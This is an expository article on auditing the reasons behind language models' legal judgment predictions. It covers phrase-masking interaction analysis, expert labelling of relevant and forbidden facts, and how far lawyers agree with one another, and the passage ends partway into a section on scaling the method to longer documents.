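# How language models reach legal judgments, and how their inference patterns compare with lawyers' reasoning

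## What it means to check the reasons behind a model's judgment

Legal judgment prediction means predicting the result of a court case from a written account of its facts. In a criminal case, the result is usually a charge, the articles of law that apply and a prison term. In a human rights court, it is a finding on whether a state violated someone's rights. Researchers used to build classifiers specifically for this task. Now they often give the facts to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and take the judgment from its continuation. Checking the reasons behind such a judgment means finding out what in the account, or in the model's computation, produced the answer, and then asking whether a lawyer would accept it as a ground for the decision.

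A model can reach the right judgment for a bad reason. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fight in which one defendant, Andy, chased and bit a man, and another, Bob, killed the same man with a shovel. SaulLM, a model trained on English-language legal texts, correctly chose assault as the charge for Andy, but the words "with a shovel" raised its score for that charge even though Bob had used the shovel.

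An accuracy score cannot show why a model chose a charge, because it only compares the model's charge with the court's. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), for instance, the prompt for cases with several defendants tells the model to act as a judge and return one charge per defendant in a fixed format. The same charge gets the same mark whether the model based it on the defendant's own acts or partly on a co-defendant's weapon.

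Many test collections also leave out the cases where the difference would show. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *MultiJustice* that CAIL2018, a standard collection of some 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases, covers only cases with one defendant and one charge. They trained five models on a wider range of cases. When there was only one charge, the best model, InternLM2, named it correctly in 84.6% of cases with one defendant and 81.4% of cases with several. Its accuracy fell sharply, to 56.2%, only when there were several defendants and several charges. The small drop in single-charge cases doesn't show that the model can keep track of several defendants, because a model can mix up who did what in these cases and still name the right charge.

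The clearest demonstration comes from much smaller networks and artificial data, where the researchers wrote the rule themselves and so knew what a correct reason would be. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated a 1993 experiment on a fictional welfare benefit with six conditions, including the applicant's age and distance from a hospital. Networks trained on 2,400 cases classified about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly. They scored only 50% to 53% on cases where eligibility depended only on the age condition, and 50% where it depended only on the distance condition, about what random guessing would achieve. The networks could do well on the ordinary test without learning all six conditions, because ineligible applicants failed about four of them on average, so four conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases.

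The same paper also covers Dutch tort law, the rules on when someone must pay for damage. The networks scored 98–99% after training on 500 examples, but they still found a duty to pay in 87.5% of cases where the act could not be imputed to the defendant. Language models have far more prior knowledge than these networks did, so the percentages do not apply to them. But for language models too, accuracy stays high as long as the good reason and the bad one lead to the same answer in nearly every test case.

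### What lawyers count as a reason

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, describe how lawyers resolve a case by arguing about the evidence, finding the governing rules, applying those rules to the facts, and weighing legal and social values against each other. A prediction system skips these steps and goes directly from the text of the facts to the outcome.

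Applying a rule usually means splitting it into elements, the separate conditions that the facts must meet. Steging and colleagues write the Dutch tort rule as five conditions that must all hold: there must be damage; the act must have caused it; the act must be unlawful; it must be imputable to the person who acted; and if the act broke a statute, the statute must have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. Some conditions have exceptions, such as a justification for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. This structure matters for judging a model because strong evidence for one element cannot make up for missing evidence for another. A severe injury, for example, doesn't show that the defendant caused it. If a model relies on a numerical score that many details of a text can raise or lower, nothing built into the score prevents this kind of offsetting.

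Defendants are generally responsible only for their own acts, so Chen and colleagues class descriptions of Bob's acts as forbidden phrases, which must not count when a model decides Andy's charge. But when people commit a crime together, one person's acts can bear on another's guilt. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two people steal together, and the principal is sentenced to two years and the accessory to one. *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* (2023) describes an earlier model that wrongly charged one of two associated offenders with theft, and attributes the error to the model's failure to consider the relationship between them. Anyone who audits a model's reasons therefore has to make a legal finding on whether the defendants acted together before deciding whether a co-defendant's act is a bad reason.

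Lawyers also argue from precedent, and research on AI and law has its own terms for this. HYPO, a program from the 1980s, compared trade-secret disputes along "dimensions", differences of fact that favour one party or the other. Its successor, CATO, organised such patterns into 26 legal factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) describes a legal factor as a stereotyped fact pattern that favours one side in a type of dispute. For example, one factor favours a plaintiff who took concrete security measures. Another favours the defendant if a competitor could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and CATO has a separate factor for a defendant who actually did so. A lawyer can argue that an earlier case shared these factors and should be followed, while the opponent looks for a factor that distinguishes the two cases.

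Unlike an element, a factor merely favors one side, and other factors can outweigh it. Factors are practical for checking models because experts defined the list, with its fine distinctions, before language models were available to test.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Producing a charge such as "intentional injury" therefore takes at least two rounds, and the token picked in each round has its own probability.

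Probabilities are awkward to explain directly because they squeeze together near 0 and 1. Researchers often convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. Chen and colleagues add up the log-odds of all the tokens in a judgment, and the total is the output score that their audit sets out to explain:

v(x) = Σ log [ pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ]

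Here x is the text of the case, and pₜ is the probability of the t-th token of the judgment, given the case and the judgment's earlier tokens. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.99, the score is about 6.8, whereas the log-odds of the two-token phrase as a whole would be about 2.1. Longer judgments also add more terms, so the score is safest for comparing versions of one case against one fixed answer. It can be computed for any answer, including one the model would not have given.

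The model processes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates these vectors based on the surrounding text. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Zhang and Ashley examined, has 36 layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, and none of them is labeled "security measures" or "Bob's act".

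Many recent models also write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. They generate the trace's tokens in the same way as any others, and the trace becomes part of the text from which they compute the verdict. The trace can therefore influence the verdict, but it may leave out other factors that influenced it.

### Three objects of study

Studies of "legal reasoning" in models examine quite different things: how phrases in the input affect the answer, the concepts and components inside the network, and the reasoning the model writes down.

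One can measure the effect of an input phrase by hiding it and checking whether the output score changes. Chen and colleagues do this for every combination of about ten phrases in a case, to detect joint effects as well as single ones. The method tests which parts of the text the answer depends on, so it is the natural way to detect whether the mention of a co-defendant's shovel affects the answer. It requires no assumption about how the network is built.

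Chen and colleagues call their audit a "mechanistic explanation method". In research on neural networks, "mechanistic" usually refers to an account of internal parts and what they do, which the audit does not give. It hides phrases by replacing their input vectors with fixed baseline values, then reads the output probabilities. Because the audit treats the network as a function of its input, two networks with entirely different internal workings would receive the same explanation if they gave the same scores on all the partly hidden versions of a case. This is adequate for asking whether Bob's acts affected Andy's charge, but it does not show which components of the network carried the effect.

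Researchers who study the inside of a network start with its activations. Zhang and Ashley trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, and could detect the presence of all 26 CATO factors. Such a result shows that information about a legal concept is available in the network and roughly where. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, since a network may carry information about security measures that makes no difference to its verdict. To show use, a researcher has to alter the activations and check whether the answer changes.

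Whether a reasoning trace is faithful and whether it is legally sound need separate tests. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz studied it by resampling parts of legal reasoning traces, stopping traces early, and probing activations to track the model's judgment as the trace went on. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* examines legal soundness, using human and model graders to assess responses by OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on human rights cases. A trace could score well on legal quality without being faithful, because a model could write a sound opinion in support of a verdict that was fixed before it began writing.

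### History: from predicting outcomes to comparing rationales

Researchers compared models' reasons with experts' reasons before the current language models existed. They studied classifiers that were each trained for one task, but the problems they found persist.

Work on predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights began in 2016 with linear models that used word counts and topics to predict whether the court would find a violation. Studies of Chinese criminal cases followed from 2017, and by 2019 neural networks had outperformed the linear models on the European cases. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) write in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* that none of this work had examined the justification for a prediction.

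Their own system read the numbered paragraphs of a case's facts, kept about 30% of them as its grounds, and predicted from those alone which articles of the human rights convention the applicant had invoked. This is easier than predicting the ruling. A legal expert marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations in 50 test cases. When the best version of the system picked as many paragraphs as the expert had marked, 53.6% of its picks matched the expert's, compared with 35.1% for random choice. In one pattern of errors, the models treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of an allegation of torture or ill-treatment, even without concrete evidence for one.

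Chalkidis and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions, the best version scored 72.8 with the whole text, 70.5 with only the paragraphs it had chosen, and 55.9 with only those it had rejected. The selection mattered, but the rejected paragraphs also contained much of the useful information.

Santosh and colleagues found cruder faults in networks trained on one widely used collection of cases. The court had declared more than a third of the training cases inadmissible, usually for procedural reasons, and the collection labelled them "no violation". Almost all of these opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, and their paragraph numbers were lower than in other cases. The networks had learned to use both cues. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with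 a violation flipped the prediction. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the F1 score of a network trained with them fell from 81 to 51.

The researchers then had an expert in the court's case law pick out such distractors and trained new networks to ignore them. In predicting which articles the court found violated, the networks' agreement with expert-marked paragraphs rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% for paragraphs chosen at random. No version reached 50% on any task.

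This disagreement is less clearly a problem than it sounds. Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients, a technique that traces an output back to input words, to infer what their networks focused on. They call the technique's reliability an open question, so some of the disagreement may come from the technique itself. The expert who worked with Chalkidis and colleagues also noted that some of the marked paragraphs can be enough to justify an allegation, so a model that misses half of them may still have sound grounds. It is also unclear how high a score to expect, because Santosh and colleagues knew of no study of how far several experts would agree on which paragraphs matter.

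## Choosing the cases and recording what experts count as a reason

Before an auditor can call a model's reason bad, people who know the law must record which reasons are good. To make this record, Chen and colleagues shorten a case, ask the model for a charge, choose ten phrases from the text, and have 16 people vote on whether each phrase justifies the charge. All the audit's conclusions depend on these votes, because a mistaken label makes a sound reason look unsound, or the reverse.

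### From a court's account to ten phrases

Chen and colleagues took the cases they examine closely from CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases. They kept the essentials of each account, such as the time, place, people and events, and removed descriptive details that did not bear on the judgment. They gave the Chinese text to BAI-Law, a model with extra training on Chinese legal texts, and an English translation to SaulLM.

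The model then receives the facts, a question about what crime the named defendant committed, and an instruction to "briefly answer the specific charge in one word". The prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "The specific charge is", so the model writes the charge first. This makes the answer's output score easy to compute, but leaves no room for the model to reason before answering. The audit therefore examines the model's immediate answer, and a model that reasons at length first might weigh the same facts differently.

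The audit needs an output score for every combination of hidden and visible phrases. Ten phrases give 1,024 versions of a case, and each further phrase doubles the number. Two lawyers with more than ten years of experience therefore picked ten informative phrases per case, and the team made sure that removing all ten would substantially change the judgment.

The rest of the account stays visible in all 1,024 versions, and nobody labels it. In the case of Andy and Bob, this background includes the statement that both defendants deceived the victim, and in another case, the insult that started a fight. The audit cannot isolate the influence of these facts because no version omits them.

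Chen and colleagues also ran the audit on 100 randomly selected cases per task, from three Chinese and two English-language collections. One English-language collection contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Nobody faces a criminal charge in that court, so the one-word prompt would not fit those cases, and they do not give another prompt in the paper.

### Sixteen votes on each phrase

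The voters sorted the phrases into three groups by majority vote. A relevant phrase is a direct reason for the judgment. An irrelevant phrase is part of the story but not a direct reason. A forbidden phrase is sensitive but misleading, and the standard example is an act by someone other than the defendant.

Chen and colleagues call the 16 voters "legal experts and volunteers" in one place and legal experts in another. All of them work in law or study it, and they have two to twelve years of experience. Three have spent more than eight years as criminal trial judges, one assists a criminal trial judge, and two are taking master's degrees in international law. The paper does not describe the other ten individually. The two lawyers who picked the phrases seem to be among the voters.

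The full votes are available for three cases. In the shovel case, the defendants Andy and Bob deceive Charlie one December morning, and the three argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model has to name Andy's crime, and Chen and colleagues accept "assault" from SaulLM and "intentional injury" from BAI-Law.

In the punch case, Andy insults Bob late one evening and the atmosphere turns tense. Dissatisfaction and anger spread, and the two start fighting chaotically. "In anger and unwillingness", Andy throws a punch that puts Bob in a coma. The accepted charges are the same as in the shovel case.

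In the robbery case, the victim is Andy, a judge walking home alone after work late on a Wednesday night. Two suspicious men with a knife follow and rob Andy on a dark road.

| Case | Relevant | Irrelevant | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | chased (14), with an axe (15), bit (15), slightly injured | morning, had an argument (13) | hit (13), with a shovel, injuring, death (15) |
| Punch | fight chaotically, threw a punch, causing, fall into a coma | tense, dissatisfaction, anger (first mention), began to (14), anger (second mention, 13), unwillingness (13) | none |
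| Robbery | holding a knife, robbed, belongings | Wednesday, night, a judge, walked, home, a day's work, dark | none |

Each number shows how many of the 16 votes went to the winning label. Phrases without a number had a unanimous vote, as 21 of the 30 did. Only 19 of the 480 votes went against the majority.

Some of the dissent makes legal sense. No voter thought anger was relevant where it "quickly spread" between the two men, but three did where it describes Andy's state of mind as he throws the punch. Three voters considered Bob's "hit" relevant to Andy's charge, and one considered the death relevant. Chen and colleagues do not report the voters' reasons, and a vote of 13 to 3 produces the same final label as a unanimous one.

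All 16 voters labelled the victim's occupation irrelevant rather than forbidden, even though Chen and colleagues use the robbery case to test for discrimination. In the printed votes, "forbidden" applies only to another person's acts and their consequences.

### What the selection leaves out

Legal experts chose cases that were straightforward and unambiguous. They also avoided cases that depend on subtle differences between countries' laws, so that a Chinese and an English-language model could judge the same facts. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the 100 cases per task as randomly selected. Both statements can be true if Chen and colleagues drew the sample from a pool that the experts had already filtered, but they do not mention such a pool.

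The case studies examine the model's reasons only for judgments it got right. That suits the aim of finding bad reasons behind correct answers. But someone deciding whether to trust a model would also want to know whether bad reasons are more common when it is wrong, and a sample without wrong answers cannot show that.

The case texts also differ from what the courts wrote. After removing irrelevant details, the team deliberately put some back, adding emotive words to the cases that test for the influence of emotional language and occupations to the cases that test for occupational bias. This is a reasonable way to test a model, since a change in the victim's job should not change the charge. But the team partly chose how much irrelevant material the texts contain. Half of the 30 phrases in the three cases are labelled "irrelevant", and fewer inserted words would give a model fewer chances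 to go wrong. The results are better evidence of how a model handles inserted distractions than of how often distractions appear in ordinary case files.

### Would a lawyer accept the labels?

A criminal charge usually depends on the defendant's state of mind as well as the act. Anger can help show that a blow was deliberate. In many common-law systems, provocation or a sudden quarrel can also reduce a killing from murder to manslaughter. That rule matters little in the punch case, where Andy gave the first insult and provocation is not normally a defence to assault.

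How experts label the facts matters more for homicide. In one example, Andy stabs Bob to death "during a conflict", and Chen and colleagues label those words irrelevant to the charge of murder. They accept that the conflict may have influenced Andy's behaviour, but hold that only the stabbing and the death contribute directly to the judgment. A defence lawyer might build the whole case on the conflict. In another case, about an attack with a kitchen knife, they use the same labels for two charges, "intentional homicide" from BAI-Law and "first-degree murder" from SaulLM, and treat "fury" as irrelevant to both. But in much of the United States, first-degree murder typically requires premeditation, and a killing in a sudden rage may be a lesser crime.

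The forbidden labels in the shovel case depend on the assumption that Andy and Bob did not act together, although the text leaves this unclear. The two men deceive Charlie together and then attack him in the same quarrel, but the text mentions no plan. The charge of "intentional injury" doesn't settle the question either, because it is also the accepted charge in another of the Chinese cases, where the defendant's own punches led to the victim's death. A court could therefore convict Andy on that charge whether or not it held him responsible for Charlie's death.

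A few labels are harder to defend. Chen and colleagues do not print the votes for their other cases, but their sorting of the effects shows which phrases they counted as relevant. In one fraud case, the defendant uses "false information" to take the victim's money, and they do not count those words as relevant, although the deception makes the taking a fraud. In another, they do count "falsely claimed". In a case where Andy threatened Bob and stole Bob's belongings, BAI-Law answers "theft" and SaulLM answers "robbery". Chen and colleagues treat the threat as irrelevant for both models, although force or the threat of force usually separates robbery from theft.

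They reply that they chose clear cases to avoid disputes over labels, and that they want to show that flawed reasons exist, without cataloguing every kind. They also regard emotions as explanations of why someone committed a crime, not as direct reasons for the judgment. Their reply is convincing for the robbery case, since the victim's job has no bearing on whether the two men committed robbery. It is less convincing for the shovel case. When two defendants attack the same person in the same quarrel, joint liability is an issue even in a short account, and shortening the account may have removed the facts that would decide it.

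### Other ways to record an expert's reasons

A phrase label shows whether a fragment of text bears directly on a charge, but not whether the fragment should raise or lower the model's score, or whether the relevant fragments together are enough to justify the charge.

A catalogue of legal factors such as CATO's records which side each factor favours, so an auditor can check whether a fact moves the model toward the correct side. But experts have to build a catalogue for each type of dispute. An issue list records the questions that a court had to resolve, so it suits grading a written argument better than labelling words in the facts.

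Experts can also highlight the passages they rely on. In the studies by Chalkidis, Santosh and their colleagues, experts marked whole paragraphs. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, argue that this can overstate how well a model agrees with an expert, since the two may rely on different words in the same paragraph. Their experts highlighted individual words, separately for each article of the human rights convention that the applicant had invoked. Experts in the earlier studies knew that the court had found a violation and looked for facts to support that finding, even if they would have decided differently. Xu and colleagues instead asked their experts to predict the outcome and highlight the facts behind their prediction.

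In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), one expert read only the facts of ten human rights cases, knowing that the court had found a violation, and extracted the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert judged whether these passages, and those picked by two automatic techniques, supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. A model can therefore get credit for a good set of reasons that differs from the first expert's. To define the criteria, four legal experts labelled twelve pilot decisions over several rounds, met to resolve their disagreements, and revised the guidelines each time.

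### How far lawyers agree with each other

Xu and colleagues later supplied the comparison between experts that Santosh and colleagues had lacked. One of their two experts had worked as a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting professor who had trained there. After ten pilot cases, both experts highlighted the facts of 40 more, giving 76 case-article pairs to compare.

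The two experts' agreement averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Scores for single pairs ranged from –0.03 to 0.56. One expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373. The first expert found nothing relevant for six pairs, while the second found nothing for only three of those six.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from vague questions. Article 6, on fair trials, has many sub-parts, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had invoked. Their average kappa was 0.15 on that article and 0.26 on the others. It was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which tends to list only the main ones, and 0.28 for the rest. Agreement also fell as the number of paragraphs rose. Xu and colleagues were surprised to find that the experts' highlights matched better when the experts predicted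 different outcomes. But their description of how they coded the predictions implies the opposite, so this result is hard to use.

Xu and colleagues then compared six classifiers with the same two experts. The kappas were between 0.09 and 0.12, at most about half the 0.24 that the experts reached with each other. Giving the classifiers the text of the convention article improved their predictions but barely changed these scores. The experts' 0.24 is a better benchmark for the models than a perfect score, because the experts themselves were far from perfect agreement.

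Lawyers agree much more on some other tasks. In *MARRO* (2025), experts labelled the role of each sentence in Indian and British supreme court judgments, for example as facts or as the final ruling. Their agreement was about 0.92, on a measure that does not correct for chance. One of the labels they disagreed on most was the ratio, the court's grounds for its decision. This is also the label closest to what an audit of reasons needs.

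More detailed instructions may not make annotators agree. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), agreement on some types of argument stayed low even after the researchers added examples and decision rules, and they concluded that the concepts themselves were the problem. They had an arbiter with a legal background settle every disagreement. They also note that many studies of legal texts use only one annotator or do not report agreement.

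By these standards, agreement among Chen and colleagues' voters is very high. Their published votes give a score of about 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. But the tasks were very different, because Xu and colleagues' experts had to find the relevant words in accounts averaging 2,764 words, while the 16 voters sorted ten phrases that senior lawyers had already picked from a few sentences.

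The same experts doing the same task can agree much less often when the material is harder. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked two legally trained annotators whether passages from French judgments applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. The annotators judged 1,015 difficult pairs of passage and article, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had accepted as matches. They agreed on 66.6% of these, a kappa of 0.33, and a third annotator settled the other 339. The first two annotators disagreed on only 2 of the 100 pairs in a control sample that o3 had rejected.

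The models also made errors more often on pairs that the annotators had disputed than on undisputed pairs, and this held for all ten models that Floro and colleagues checked. Two-thirds of their best system's false matches were on disputed pairs. This is partly because the third annotator rejected most of the disputed pairs, which made up 56% of all the pairs where a false match was possible. If criminal charges follow the same pattern, an audit that keeps only clear cases leaves out many of the cases where a model is most likely to be wrong.

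## Extracting the phrase interactions behind a judgment

The extraction step turns the ten chosen phrases into a list of interactions, each with a positive or negative effect on the model's score for its own answer. Chen and colleagues hide the phrases in every possible combination, record the score each time, and solve for effects whose sums reproduce every recorded score. They use the experts' labels only after this list is complete.

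### Scoring every version of a case

After the model generates a charge for the full case, the auditor scores that same charge for each partly hidden version. The auditor places the charge after the prompt, reads the probability that the model gives to each of the charge's tokens, converts these probabilities to log-odds, and sums them to get the output score, so the model doesn't generate any new text at this stage.

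Let v(T) be the score when T is the set of chosen phrases that remain visible. Then v(∅) is the score with all the chosen phrases hidden, and v(N) is the score with all of them visible. In the shovel case, one of the 1,024 versions hides only "hit", so the model reads something like "Bob … Charlie with a shovel".

Deleting a phrase to test its effect on the model's score would also change the length and grammar of the sentence. Replacing the phrase's input vectors, called embeddings, with a fixed baseline value keeps its place in the text. The baseline should carry no information, but no vector is obviously neutral to a network. For example, an all-zero vector might be unlike any input the model was trained on, so the score could change because the input is strange rather than because a fact is missing.

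Chen and colleagues therefore train the baseline values, choosing those that give the sparsest interactions, meaning the fewest sizeable effects. This criterion favours short explanations but does not guarantee a neutral substitute. Every effect is also relative to the baseline, so an effect of 0.3 for "bit" means the score is 0.3 higher with that word than with the trained vector in its place.

### AND effects

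An AND interaction adds its effect only when all its phrases are visible. For a single phrase a, the effect is the change in score when a appears on its own, v(a) − v(∅). For a pair, it is what remains of the joint score after subtracting what each phrase adds alone:

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

The last term has a plus sign because subtracting v(a) and v(b) removes the starting score twice. The general formula for a set of phrases S is:

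I_AND(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here |S|, the number of phrases in S, is the order of the interaction. For three phrases, the interaction equals the score with all three visible, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single phrases, minus v(∅).

Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. When people work in a group, the group's dividend is the part of its earnings that its members and the smaller groups within it do not already account for. If a carpenter earns 100 a day alone, an electrician earns 50 alone, and the two earn 300 together, the pair's dividend is 150. If they earned less than 150 together, the dividend would be negative. In the audit, phrases correspond to the workers and the output score to their earnings.

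In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a note on deep neural networks (DNNs), Li and Zhang (2023) cite an earlier proof that only this formula for AND effects reproduces the score of every masked version. The formula is unique because v(∅) fixes the starting point, each single-phrase score then fixes one single-phrase effect, each pair's score fixes one pair effect, and so on up to the full set.

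### OR effects

An OR interaction adds its effect as soon as any of its phrases is visible, and the effect disappears only when all of them are hidden. Li and Zhang give the example of a film review that contains the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. To measure such effects, one starts from the full text and hides phrases:

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

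N∖T means all the chosen phrases except those in T. For a single phrase, the formula gives the drop in score when that phrase alone is hidden. It is the AND formula with the visible and hidden states swapped and the sign reversed.

### A two-phrase example

Suppose a case has only two chosen phrases, a and b. The score is 0 when both are hidden, 1 when only a is visible, 0.5 when only b is visible, and 3 when both are. If AND interactions have to explain the whole score, the effects are:

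- a: 1 − 0 = 1
- b: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- a and b together: 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5

If OR interactions have to explain it, the effects are:

- a: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- b: 3 − 1 = 2
- a or b: −(3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0) = −1.5

Adding up the active effects gives the right score in every case:

| Visible phrases | Score | Active AND effects | Active OR effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | none | none |
| a | 1 | 1 | 2.5 − 1.5 |
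| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5 |
| a and b | 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 |

The two lists fit equally well but describe the model differently. In the AND list, each phrase raises the score, and having both raises it further. In the OR list, each phrase adds much more, but the score drops by 1.5 if either or both appear. More masking can't show which description is better, because the example already uses all four possible versions.

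### Dividing the score between the two forms

A real model may contain both kinds of pattern, so Chen and colleagues divide each score into two parts and apply the AND formula to one and the OR formula to the other:

v_and(T) = 0.5 · v(T) + γ_T

v_or(T) = 0.5 · v(T) − γ_T

The adjustable number γ_T moves part of the score from one side to the other, and there is one such number for every masked version. Any choice of these numbers reproduces all the scores, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues choose the numbers that minimise the total strength of the interactions:

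Σ |I_AND(S)| + Σ |I_OR(S)|, summed over every non-empty set S

This loss resembles LASSO, a statistical technique that penalises the absolute size of a model's coefficients and so pushes many to zero. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, justify the loss by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

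In the two-phrase example, the AND list has a total strength of 3 and the OR list has 6. An even split, with every γ_T at zero, gives 4.5. The AND list therefore has the lowest loss of the three. No division can have a total below 3, because every effect is active when both phrases are visible, and the effects must add up to 3.

A mixture of AND and OR interactions is sometimes simpler than AND interactions alone. Chen, Lou and colleagues describe a toy function of five yes-or-no inputs, one part of which is worth 1 if at least one of two inputs is present. A single OR interaction with an effect of 1 can represent this part. Representing it with AND interactions takes three, with an effect of 1 for each input and −1 for the pair to avoid double counting when both are present. The whole function takes four interactions with a mixture and six with AND interactions alone.

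However, the loss does not always give a unique answer. In the two-phrase example, an effect of 0.5 for a, an AND effect of 2 for the pair and an OR effect of 0.5 for the pair also reproduce all four scores, and their total strength is again 3. This is possible because two single-phrase effects of equal size can be exchanged for an AND effect and an OR effect of that size on the pair. The OR effect is active when either phrase is visible, and the AND effect is added when both are, so the exchange leaves the scores unchanged. In this example, it also leaves the total strength unchanged.

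This ambiguity can be large. Chen, Lou and colleagues extracted interactions twice from BERT, an earlier language model, on a task of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The two runs differed only in the starting values of the γ_T, but only 21% of their 100 strongest interactions overlapped. They proposed extracting interactions from several models at once with a loss that favours interactions the models share, but the legal audit uses the simpler loss. Since the experts' labels apply to the phrases inside each interaction, two equally good lists could give the same judgment different reliability ratios, which measure how much of the interaction strength is legitimate.

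High-order interactions are also more sensitive to noise. Chen, Lou and colleagues show that if each score contains a small independent random error, the variance of an interaction's effect doubles with every phrase added to the interaction. At order ten, the typical error in the effect is 32 times the error in a single score. Li and Zhang suggest letting the reproduced scores differ slightly from the real ones, for example by up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), so that the method does not have to add interactions just to fit noise.

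### Which interactions count as salient

After the optimisation, most effects are close to zero. Chen and colleagues call an interaction salient if its effect is above 5% of the strongest effect. In the punch case, SaulLM's strongest effect is 0.79, for "threw a punch", so the threshold is about 0.04. About 0.5% of the interactions in their samples were salient, or roughly ten of the 2,048 candidates in a case.

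The weak interactions are still substantial in total, though. In the punch case, SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, for a total of about 3.9. The other 1,998 averaged only 0.005, but their total was about 10. For BAI-Law, the corresponding totals are about 2.4 and 8. So even a list of 50 interactions, far longer than the salient set, contains less than a third of the total strength. Many of the weak effects may cancel out, since some are positive and others negative. But the effects are only guaranteed to match the scores exactly when every interaction is included, and people read only the short list.

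### What single-word scores miss

Many explanation methods are simpler and give each word or phrase one number, called its attribution. A common choice is the Shapley value, another idea from game theory. It is the average amount a phrase adds to the score over all the orders in which the phrases could be revealed. Li and Zhang note that dividing each AND effect equally among its phrases, then adding up each phrase's shares, gives the same number.

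In the two-phrase example, the Shapley value of a is its own effect of 1 plus half of the pair's 1.5, or 1.75, and the Shapley value of b is 1.25. But a model in which a added 1.75 and b added 1.25, regardless of the other phrase, would have the same Shapley values, so these values do not show that half of the final score in the example depends on the two phrases appearing together.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "this movie is not bad". An attribution method marks "not" and "bad" as important, while an interaction can show that the two words together reverse the sentiment. As an invented example, suppose a model's score for "positive review" is 0 with both words hidden, −1 with only "not" visible, −2 with only "bad" visible, and 2 with both visible. The AND effect of the pair is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 5. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad",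 so "bad" looks mildly positive, although on its own it lowers the score by 2.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a real classifier. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately attributed positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails" and missed the double negative.

Legal reasons often combine facts, such as the threat and the taking in a robbery. An interaction between the phrases describing these facts can show whether the model's score depends on them together, which a single number for "threatened" can't. It still wouldn't show that the model understood the threat as the means of taking the property.

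In the shovel case, the ten chosen phrases do not include the names Andy and Bob. The audit therefore cannot extract an interaction between "Bob" and "with a shovel", and it does not directly measure how the model's score depends on who held the weapon.

### Cost and access

A ten-phrase case has 1,024 masked versions, from which 1,024 AND effects and 1,024 OR effects are computed, counting the empty set in each. A case with twenty phrases would require more than a million inputs, and one with thirty more than a billion. The main comparison by Chen and colleagues, with three models per collection, requires about 1.5 million masked inputs before any training of baseline values.

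Chen and colleagues say that 10 to 12 phrases are usually enough, and that a "phrase" can be a whole sentence or paragraph if necessary. Longer phrases cover more text with the same amount of computation, but the audit can't separate the facts within a phrase. If a whole sentence about Bob's attack were one phrase, the audit could measure the influence of the sentence but not of the shovel alone.

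They also suggest using a quick attribution method to find the important phrases before extracting interactions. This could miss phrases that matter only in combination, since their individual attributions may be small.

The audit requires more access to the model than a chat interface that only returns text. The auditor needs the probability of every token in a fixed answer to compute the output score, including tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. The auditor also has to replace embeddings inside the model to hide phrases, and training the baseline values requires many further computations with the model. In practice, the auditor needs the model's weights or the help of the company that holds them.

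### Extending the method to longer documents

A real case file can contain hundreds of relevant phrases, far too many to test every combination. Several newer methods save computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those.

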